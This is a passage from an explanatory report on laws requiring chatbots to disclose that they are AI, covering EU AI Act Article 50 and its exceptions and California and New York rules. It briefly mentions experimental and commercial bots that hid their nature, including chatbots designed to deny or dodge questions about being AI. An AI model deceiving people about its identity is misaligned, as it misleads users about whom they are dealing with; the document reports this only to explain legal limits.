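The European Union has mostly decided against letting chatbots hide what they are. Article 50(1) of its AI Act requires providers of AI systems meant to interact directly with people to design them so that people learn they are dealing with AI. Providers are roughly the organisations that develop such systems or market them under their own name. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, this duty applies from 2 August 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

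The Digital Omnibus, a July 2026 amendment, left that date unchanged. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed many of the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 or August 2028. It also gave providers of generative systems already on the market four more months, until 2 December 2026, to add machine-readable marks to their output. The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the amendment replaced only one paragraph of Article 50, about codes of practice. The chatbot duty is therefore in force in December 2026.

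Providers can omit the notice if it is obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and careful person that they are dealing with AI. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) interpret this exception narrowly. An average member of the likely audience must have almost no doubt, and it isn't enough that people generally know chatbots exist. A coding assistant available only to professional developers qualifies, but a helpdesk chatbot whose replies people might attribute to a human does not.

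The other exception covers systems that the law authorises for detecting, preventing, investigating or prosecuting crimes, such as an AI undercover agent. It does not cover systems that the public uses to report crimes. It resembles the policy that Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues describe, because lawmakers approve the deception in advance without asking the people deceived. But its purpose is to protect the public, not to make cooperation easier.

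The AI Act also excludes systems developed and used solely for scientific research. The European Commission gives the example of a study that tests whether people can tell a spoken AI from a human. Experiments with disguised bots can therefore continue, subject to the usual ethical standards for research.

Under the guidelines, several practices from the earlier experiments would not be enough in ordinary business:

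- A sales chatbot can't wait until after the purchase to identify itself, because the notice must come no later than the start of the first interaction.
- A vague word such as "assistant" doesn't count as disclosure, and neither does a sentence in the terms and conditions.
- A chatbot can't be designed to deny or avoid questions about what it is, because it has to disclose its nature when someone asks.

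One notice at the start is usually enough, but according to the guidelines, riskier uses, such as AI companions and financial or health advice, are likely to need reminders. Article 50(1) does not ban human-like speech, so a company could still combine a clear notice with the interjections and fillers that made truck drivers more responsive.

An AI agent that makes bookings or negotiates contracts must disclose that it is an AI and whom it is acting for. Disclosing whom it is acting for might soften the effect of disclosing that it is an AI, as naming a human beneficiary did in the experiments by von Schenk and colleagues.

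However, the duty covers only direct interaction. If a tenant has ChatGPT draft an email to a landlord, then reviews and sends it, Article 50(1) does not require anyone to tell the landlord. The uncertainty that Dvorak and colleagues studied will therefore remain common even where every chatbot identifies itself.

### State laws in the United States

In the United States, disclosure rules vary by state, and some depend on the bot's purpose. California's Senate Bill 1001, which took effect in 2019, covers bots used online to sell something or influence a vote. It prohibits using such a bot to mislead people in California about its artificial identity in order to deceive them about the content of a message. Anyone who clearly discloses that they are using a bot is not liable. The law doesn't require disclosure when a bot is used without these aims, and it probably wouldn't cover a phone call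 like the loan offer because it applies only to online communication.

Laws on companion chatbots, which are designed to meet users' social needs or maintain a relationship with them, go further. California's Senate Bill 243, as enacted in 2025, requires operators to disclose that a companion chatbot is AI if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking it was human. If the operator knows that the user is a minor, it must disclose this even if no reasonable person would be misled and, by default, repeat the reminder at least every three hours during a continuing conversation. The law does not cover bots used only for customer service.

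New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires operators to tell users that they are talking to a machine. Operators must give this notice at the start of an interaction, though they need not give the opening notice more than once a day, and must repeat it at least every three hours if the conversation continues. As enacted, the law applies to adults as well as minors, and it requires the notice even for users who already know they are talking to a machine.
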